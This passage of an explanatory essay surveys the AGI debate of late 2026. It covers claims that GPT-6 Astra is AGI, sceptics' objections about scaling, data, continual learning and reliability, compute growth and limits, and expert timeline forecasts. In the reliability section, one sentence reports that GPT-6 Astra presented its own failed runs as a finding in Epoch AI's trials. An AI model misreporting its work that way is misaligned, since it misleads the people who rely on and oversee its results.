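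A reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same, and questions whether they are asking the right question. Another objection is that outputs are not comparable evidence of intelligence in people and in models, because the concept of intelligence comes from people, while engineers built language models to predict tokens.

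If AGI means the ability to do certain things, how a system was built does not determine whether it qualifies, but it does affect what we can infer about its untested abilities from its tested ones. Human abilities tend to go together, so a person who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly count the circles in a picture. The best models of late 2026 can solve problems no mathematician could, but they still often miscount. Exams and conversation are therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person.

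### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters on 3 September 2026. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but let users decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

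A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept for the company's mission, even a spiritual one, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese analysis. Some terms of the agreement once depended on the arrival of AGI, but they now depend on fixed dates, so OpenAI can use the word without changing the contract.

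Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra, which had been trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). In the same post, he promised 400,000 more chips. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*).

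Neither man named a test or threshold that Astra had passed. Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research and consulting firm Forrester, agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing but also criticises Marcus for moving the debate. Marcus had helped develop Hendrycks's definition of AGI, which compares a model with a well-educated adult, but then turned to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which look more like superintelligence.

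The strongest evidence for the announcements was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with ARC Prize's standard harness, and Astra scored only 62.7% with it. ARC Prize does not regard even a full score as proof of AGI. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told ACS, a professional body for computing, that the games measure only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. He doubts there will ever be a single test of AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general.

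OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set a higher bar in a 2023 interview quoted by a commenter in a Hacker News thread started by intenex. He said he "wouldn't call that done with the mission", referring to an AI that was very good but could not discover new physics.

### What Hassabis and Legg think is missing

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his co-founder Shane Legg think AGI is close but not here. Hassabis argues that large language models alone will not be enough, according to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*. In interviews he has listed continual learning, long-term planning and consistency among the missing abilities. He also wants a system to be able to invent theories, for example to come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. He expects scaling to supply much of what AGI needs, though one or two new breakthroughs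 may also be needed.

Legg's standard is lower. His "minimal AGI" can do the kinds of mental task that people can typically do. In late 2025 he said that models already surpassed most people in languages and general knowledge but were behind in continual learning and some visual reasoning, such as counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. He did not think any of these gaps was a fundamental obstacle.

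The best support for this position is how quickly other gaps have closed, such as the one on ARC-AGI-3. But that is weak evidence about continual learning, which has no comparable series of rising scores. Legg and Hassabis name many of the same weaknesses as the sceptics, and the two sides disagree mainly about how hard those weaknesses will be to fix.

### Doubts that scaling is enough

The most quoted evidence of doubt is a survey for *Future of AI Research*, a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Van der Weij reports that 67% of the 475 respondents were from universities and 19% from companies. According to The Decoder, 60% thought that human-like reasoning would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, meaning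 that they work with explicit rules and symbols.

The survey report appeared in March 2025, before ARC-AGI-3 existed and before models solved famous open problems in mathematics. The question is ambiguous. Someone who takes "current approaches" to mean pretraining alone may answer differently from someone who includes reinforcement learning and long reasoning. A respondent could also think that scaling will supply nine tenths of what AGI needs and still answer "unlikely". The survey is good evidence of what academic researchers thought then, but weak evidence of how they judge the models of late 2026.

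Ilya Sutskever said in 2024 that pretraining was levelling off. A year later, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. In his view, making training a hundred times larger would not by itself transform what models can do, because they generalise far worse than people.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Sutskever was early but partly right (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026). He expects models to be superhuman at programming large clusters of GPUs within a few years, making experiments much easier to run and good ideas more valuable relative to good engineering. But he doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature.

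François Chollet argues that the focus on ever larger models confused memorised skill with general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). His reasons were that the leading companies had stopped publishing their research and that language models had drawn attention away from everything else. According to the abstract of his 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

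When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he expected a leading model to master it in about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted it. After Astra's result, he wrote that this "happened about 2x faster than I anticipated", according to a thread started by intenex. He added that the new models would challenge opinions people had formed by using older ones. Pixel Magazine reports that he also moved his AGI forecast earlier, but the quote above is only about the test.

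Astra's success is evidence against the prediction that AI would need a quite different method to learn unfamiliar games efficiently. It does not refute Chollet's view of pretraining, because the leading models of 2026 rely on reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as pretraining.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach is less certain than the other sceptics. He has described today's training as brute force compared with how a brain organises itself while interacting with the world, but he does not rule out that brute force could be enough.

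### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, thinks language models are the wrong approach to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors build up as a model writes. If each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error the model cannot recover from, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of staying correct (0.99^100), and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about 0.004%.

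The weak point of LeCun's formula is its assumption that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and outside software can reject a wrong step. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far too long to have had a realistic chance of success under the formula.

LeCun's other main argument is that a system needs to learn from the physical world, and that text contains too little information about it. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes of visual data a second, or roughly 10^14 bytes in total. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model.

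LeCun proposes a network that predicts an abstract summary of what happens next and uses those predictions to plan. He does not recommend generating video pixel by pixel, because most details, such as the exact movement of leaves, are unpredictable and irrelevant. In 2025 his team at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data. The model could control robots to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. The result is encouraging given so little robot data, but the tasks were very simple.

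Brockman thinks the argument over the limits of text models is settled. In March 2026 OpenAI prioritised its reasoning models over world models such as Sora, which it regarded as "a different branch of the tech tree". Results since then support Brockman's view in mathematics and programming, but support LeCun's more in robotics, where no system can yet do housework reliably.

Most people in this debate have a financial interest in their answer, including several sceptics:

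| Person | View | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | AGI may already be here | President of OpenAI |
| Jensen Huang | AGI has arrived | Nvidia sells the chips used for training |
| Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg | AGI is close, but some abilities are missing | Google DeepMind develops Gemini |
| Ilya Sutskever | Further progress needs new ideas | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company organised around research |
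| François Chollet | Scaling alone does not produce efficient learning | Co-founded Ndea, which works on a different method |
| Yann LeCun | Language models are the wrong road | Co-founded AMI Labs, which develops world models |

These interests are a reason to give little weight to anyone's unsupported opinion, but they do not affect whether an argument is sound. The main objections to scaling can be checked against what models do.

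### Do models need too much data?

A common estimate is that a child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by age 13. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has processed roughly 100,000 times as many. If models need that much more data to learn the same things, they may be learning in a less general way, and they will do badly where data is scarce.

One reply, based on LeCun's own estimate, is that a young child receives about as many bytes as a language model if sight counts. But children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so visual data can't explain the whole difference. Another reply is that evolution did much of a child's training in advance. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which is far too little to store the knowledge in a language model, but it could contain a much better learning method.

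The most useful evidence separates how much a model cost to train from how much experience it then needs to learn something new. When the software preserved its reasoning, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per game level on average than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even once AI could finish the games. Measured by actions, a model that was extremely expensive to train can learn a new game from less experience than a person needs.

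Case and Danger show in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that some of the expensive training may be avoidable. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network. It uses built-in knowledge of basic patterns to search for a short program that explains the examples in each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles for $0.000035 each. That is far below the 95.8% that GPT-6.2 Astra reached on ARC-AGI-2, and the built-in patterns are the kind of human knowledge that Sutton warns against relying on in his "bitter lesson". But combining AlexNot with the best neural system from the previous year's contest gave 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger argue for such combinations, not for a return to purely symbolic AI.

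Inefficient training makes AGI more expensive but does not rule it out, as long as enough data exists. The objection that training is inefficient is strongest for robots, because recorded movements are scarce.

### Can models keep learning after training?

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release, so it can use what is in its current conversation but starts the next one with the same parameters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this was the main reason models could not replace office workers, who become useful by learning a company's preferences and correcting their own mistakes over months. He compared it to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, none of whom would learn to play well because each tries once and then leaves written notes for the next.

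Developers reply that long conversations and searchable notes, their existing workarounds, may be enough. If a worker reads, hears and writes a total of 30,000 words a day, that is about 40,000 tokens, so a model that can handle a million tokens at once could hold roughly five working weeks of that experience.

Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning within a game, but this did not give it lasting skill. Huxiu points out that Astra discarded the notation it invented for a game after using it and could not build on it in later tasks. A person who had solved fifty such games would probably be better at the next one.

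Companies can add new knowledge by training new models, which they now release every few months. Everyone gets the general improvements, but a customer's model does not learn from its work for that customer. Fine-tuning could in principle teach it from that work, though it can also make a model forget other things.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists Patel among the people who changed their forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic, and says Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel could still think continual learning is unsolved but expect faster AI research to solve it. As of late 2026, continual learning is still the clearest example of an ability that ordinary people have and current models lack.

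### Do models understand how the world works?

A world model is an internal representation of a situation that a system can use to predict what would happen if something changed. Marcus has argued for about a decade that AI needs explicit world models built from symbols. A language model without them might learn which words usually follow others but not represent what the words describe.

A 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues gave evidence against the strongest version of this objection. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

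However, such internal models can be badly flawed even when a system predicts well in normal conditions. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

Astra provided much stronger evidence of usable world models. It planned its moves in ARC-AGI-3 using its own shorthand. It built more elaborate tools in a separate set-up that let it write programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

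Marcus called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product, Astra, used symbolic world models in some of its most impressive work. This supports his claim that such models are useful, but it supports his criticism of scaling only if OpenAI built in a special mechanism for them. If Astra learned to write symbols through ordinary training, scaling produced what Marcus said was missing. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because, as Marcus himself complains, OpenAI has not explained how the system works.

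The games also have fixed rules and show the player everything on a small grid. Models still lose track of lines and objects in ordinary pictures, so they may represent a simple game well but a cluttered kitchen poorly.

### Do models fail on anything new?

Chollet and Marcus have long argued that models recombine what is in their training data and fail outside it. Marcus's favourite recent example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models did well with few disks and failed completely with more, although the procedure is the same. Marcus says in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that later work vindicated the Apple study.

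Critics of the study replied that the longer puzzles tested the ability to produce long answers as much as reasoning. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. A list of that many moves can exceed a model's output limit. Models could also write a short program that solved the puzzle for any number of disks, but that program was probably in their training data, so it is poor evidence of reasoning about new problems.

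Open mathematical problems are a better test, because there is no existing solution for a model to memorise. By the end of 2026, models had helped to solve some of the most famous ones, and Astra had learned to play games it had never seen. These results contradict the claim that models only repeat their training data.

A narrower version of the objection still holds up. Sutskever illustrated it in 2025 with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does almost as well. He expected the second student to have the better career. He thought models were like the first, because developers train them on huge numbers of problems that resemble the tests.

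On this view, models should be excellent at new problems of a familiar kind and much weaker at unfamiliar kinds of work. Marcus expected the same of Astra, which he thought would do best where answers can be checked. The evidence mostly fits. Models can prove new theorems, but they did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. ARC-AGI-3 fits less well because its games were built to be unlike one another, though they share a format and have clear ways to win.

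### Are models too unreliable?

Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can complete 12-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. The exact figures are doubtful, since METR no longer has enough hard tasks to measure the newest models precisely. If they are correct, the drop would be about tenfold, compared with the roughly fivefold drop METR found for earlier models. Many jobs require a success rate far above 80%.

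People make mistakes too, and companies have long used reviews and tests to catch them. If AI work is cheap, a company can run a task several times and compare the results. Repeated attempts work very well in mathematics, where a proof checker rejects every invalid step, so a model that fails nine times out of ten can still produce a proof that is known to be correct.

In other work, it matters most whether anyone knows which answers are wrong. Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 tasks correctly. If it flags 18 of its 20 failures, only two mistakes stay hidden, and a person can concentrate on the flagged cases. If it flags none, someone has to check all 100. Current models often resemble the second case. In Epoch AI's trials, for example, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a finding.

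The problem gets worse when a model makes a long series of decisions without a clear measure of success. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on rent and approved employees' leave requests without proper judgement, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

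## How do forecasters get from scaling trends to dates?

Most forecasts that start from scaling trends take three steps. The forecaster projects how fast the inputs to AI will grow, converts those inputs into some measure of ability, and chooses the level of ability that counts as AGI. The first step has fairly good data behind it, and it also tests the fourth premise of the argument from scaling, that chips, electricity, data and money can keep growing. The other two steps rely much more on judgement, which is one reason forecasters who see the same trends give dates from 2027 to 2050 and beyond.

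### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the figures come from Epoch AI. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* covers chip sales, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* covers all available capacity. The last two rows come from studies Epoch AI published in 2024.

| Input | Growth |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year since 2024, after about 6 times in 2023 |
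| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3 times a year since 2022 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times a year since August 2024 |
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times a year from 2010 to 2024 |
| Efficiency of training methods | About 3 times a year |

Efficiency here means that a newer method reaches the same loss with less compute. Forecasters often multiply the last two rows to get the growth of "effective compute", the compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same loss. Growth rates of 4.5 and 3 times a year multiply to about 13-fold a year.

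These rates cannot all continue. If the largest training run grows 4.5 times a year and the supply of AI chips grows only 2.5 times, the run's share of the world's chips grows 1.8 times a year. A share that starts at 2% would reach 100% in less than seven years.

Power use has followed its trend closely so far. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the power needs of leading systems doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 megawatts. At that growth rate, the largest system would need about 850 megawatts by September 2026. Epoch AI put the largest data centre that month, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts.

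Reasoning models and agents also need inference compute. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold.

### When might the limits bind?

Epoch AI's main study of the limits, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow in 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible. The last column below shows when training runs would reach the bottom of each range if they grew fourfold a year from GPT-4's release.

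| Limit | Largest run possible in 2030 (operations) | Bottom of the range reached |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2028 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Around the end of 2028 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2029 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 2031 |

A limit could take effect sooner, because the ranges describe the supply in 2030 and there will be less in 2028. The ranges are also very wide. At fourfold annual growth, training compute would take more than three years to go from the bottom of the power range to the top.

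Power has not stopped the largest sites from growing. The 2024 study expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Colossus 2 was close to the low end of that range four years early. Chip sales are still growing quickly, but much more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

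Money may run short first, although the 2024 study did not treat it as a separate limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies as a group have to draw on savings or raise outside money to keep building. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter and that its spending has grown about fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would raise its annual spending from about $40 billion to $2.6 trillion, or around 8% of the current output of the United States. The growth will have to slow before then unless AI earns enormous sums.

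*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that the stock of public text is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The 216 trillion tokens that Hoffmann's team calculated for a model with 10 trillion parameters would take up most of that stock. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning and model-generated text. A shortage of text has not stopped pretraining from improving, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026.

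### From compute to ability

The most elaborate attempt at the second step is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by using the brain as a yardstick:

1. She estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. She used this and other facts from biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. These are the "biological anchors". The lowest anchor is the computation one brain does while growing up. At about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest is all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, or about 10⁴¹. Cotra put most of her weight on anchors between the two, which assume a network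 roughly as powerful as a brain and use scaling laws to estimate its training.
3. She projected when a developer could afford that much compute, given cheaper chips, better methods and larger budgets.

Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. Her anchors for the training compute required span 17 powers of ten, so the date depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as the lowest anchor, which she had weighted at only 5%, and GPT-4 did not transform the economy.

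Cotra underestimated how quickly training methods would improve. She expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, but Epoch AI later estimated that it halved about every eight months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 5, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of 512. In 2022 she moved her median forecast to about 2040. By March 2026 she expected agents to handle 100-hour tasks by the end of that year, according to daily.dev's *Import AI 448*.

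Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) on growth in effective compute rather than comparisons with the brain. He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 powers of ten from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and thought models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright secondary-school student over the same period. He expected another 3 to 6 powers of ten by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, as well as gains from giving models tools and time to reason. He thought a second jump of the same size would take models to the level of an expert, so he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

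Aschenbrenner's projection of the inputs has held up well. He expected the largest computing cluster of 2026 to use about a gigawatt, almost exactly what Colossus 2 uses. His conversion of those inputs into capabilities is much weaker, because it rests on one earlier jump and on a comparison with schoolchildren that nobody can measure. GPT-4 knew more law than any secondary-school student but was worse than most of them at counting. He also thought spending and chip production could make such large leaps only once, so if AGI does not arrive by the early 2030s, it could take much longer.

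### How far one extrapolation can move

A third method skips the inputs and extends a trend in ability. Time horizons suit this because they are in units of human working time. In May 2026, METR gave a preview of Claude Mythos an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

time until the threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / 3.1 hours)

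A working month is about 167 hours, which is 5.75 doublings away. With a doubling time of 131 days, that takes 753 days, so the date is May 2028. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and for METR's other doubling times. METR measured the doubling times for 50% success, so the dates in the table depend on the assumption that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate.

| Threshold at 80% success | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 7 months |
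|---|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | September 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 |
| One working month (167 hours) | October 2027 | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | August 2028 | September 2029 | October 2031 |

The dates span five years, although every cell starts from the same measurement. No evidence shows which threshold corresponds to AGI, or whether any does. The dates also depend on the starting measurement. The best measured horizon 18 days earlier was 1.5 hours, and starting from that figure would move the middle date from May 2028 to September or October.

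The type of task can matter even more than the threshold. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that, by the end of 2026, models would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The predicted horizon at 90% reliability was hours or days. A forecaster could therefore date the arrival of a one-working-year horizon to the past or to the 2030s, depending on the tasks and the success rate.

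### What forecasters expect now

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the group's latest forecast. Two weeks later, Shane Legg gave his odds for "minimal AGI", according to Digg. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date forward.

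The largest surveys give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) who answered in April and May. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

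| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them alone over the world's best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | AI that can do the kinds of mental task people typically can | Over 50% before 2028; provisionally 65% |
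| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Panel of experts | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 |
| Panel of superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |
| Survey of researchers | Machines that outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |

The panel was asked when most panelists would agree that such AI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, so its median dates are earlier than they would be without that assumption. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050, which makes the overall chance by then about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s.

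Different definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give their second milestone, which is at least as demanding as the panel's, a 35–65% chance before 2028. The gap is also partly due to timing, because the panel answered before AI solved its most famous mathematical problems and before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. But even in May the experts expected a sharp slowdown. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours, that means a doubling time of at least 18 months, several times longer than METR had measured. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the general public.

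Survey answers also depend heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues got a 50% date of 2047 when they asked about machines doing every task, but 2116 when they asked about every occupation. Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do any job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the over-representation of researchers who are optimistic about their field.

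No group of forecasters is clearly the right one to trust. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that company leaders know most about the next models but use unclear definitions. Superforecasters, unlike the leaders, have no obvious commercial interest in the answer. They also have a proven record of predicting events in the near future, but that record may not carry over to something as new as AGI.

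### Why the AI Futures dates moved later and then earlier

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development during 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The median can fall after the most likely year because forecasts usually have a long tail of later dates, since delays can add decades while the earliest possible date is today.

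Kokotajlo's dates have since moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI rapidly improving itself | Median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Median November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
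| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project expects it to come before the superhuman researcher.

In December 2025, the group moved its dates later because its new model assumed a smaller research speedup from AI that could not yet fully automate coding. Early results seemed to support the change. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, after getting more data.

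In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then added a method that avoids time horizons, because they could not say what horizon an automated coder would need. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

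This method is also sensitive to its inputs. The date would be May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2, a figure from METR's own study of programmers, and September 2027 with an uplift of 4, which Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. METR thought its figure was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them.

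In November the group moved its dates again, mainly because METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's chart shows the yearly gain on Anthropic's capability index rising from about 15 points to about 29. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

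They then forecast the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Coding and research uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
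| Uplift that staff report themselves | Mid-2028 |

Nearly all of these methods use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate of its speed-up, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If hiring, better data or a late switch to large-scale reinforcement learning caused more of the speed-up than METR thinks, most of the dates would move later.

The November result also fits poorly with the group's other findings. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but in August they had found that overall progress was only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. AI may have become more useful to researchers than its other abilities suggest, or the 1.7 estimate may be too high.

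### Which forecasts can be scored?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be scored yet, but many forecasts of smaller steps can. The writer Benjamin Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known public predictions. The first two rows below come from older forecasting contests.

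| Forecast | Expected | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 (made in 2021) | 13% | 50% | Too slow |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (made in 2022) | 2.3% chance from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts | Happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem (survey of over 1,000 researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
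| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| Measurable progress in *AI 2027* (April 2025) | The scenario's pace | 70–90% of it | Too fast |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive) | Yes | Missed | Too fast |
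| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman) | Yes | Missed | Too fast |

Researchers and professional forecasters mostly underestimated progress, while company leaders expected too much too soon. Todd found that the leaders were not far off, as what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. He thinks he underestimated progress himself partly because he expected the faster pace that began in 2024 to slow towards the older trend.

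The largest surprise was in mathematics. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. This happened about a year later. Economic forecasts were more accurate, since Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or output so far.

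The record does not justify moving every forecast earlier by the same amount. Several of the errors share a cause, the faster progress since 2024, so they are weaker evidence than five independent mistakes would be. Mathematics is also where reinforcement learning works best, so the errors there may not carry over to other fields. The forecasts that can be scored are not a fair sample either, because by late 2026 it is possible to show that a forecast of 2054 was too late, but not yet that it was too early.

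Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* states this prediction more precisely and gives that version about a 6% chance of coming true.

### Do benchmark trends carry over to work?

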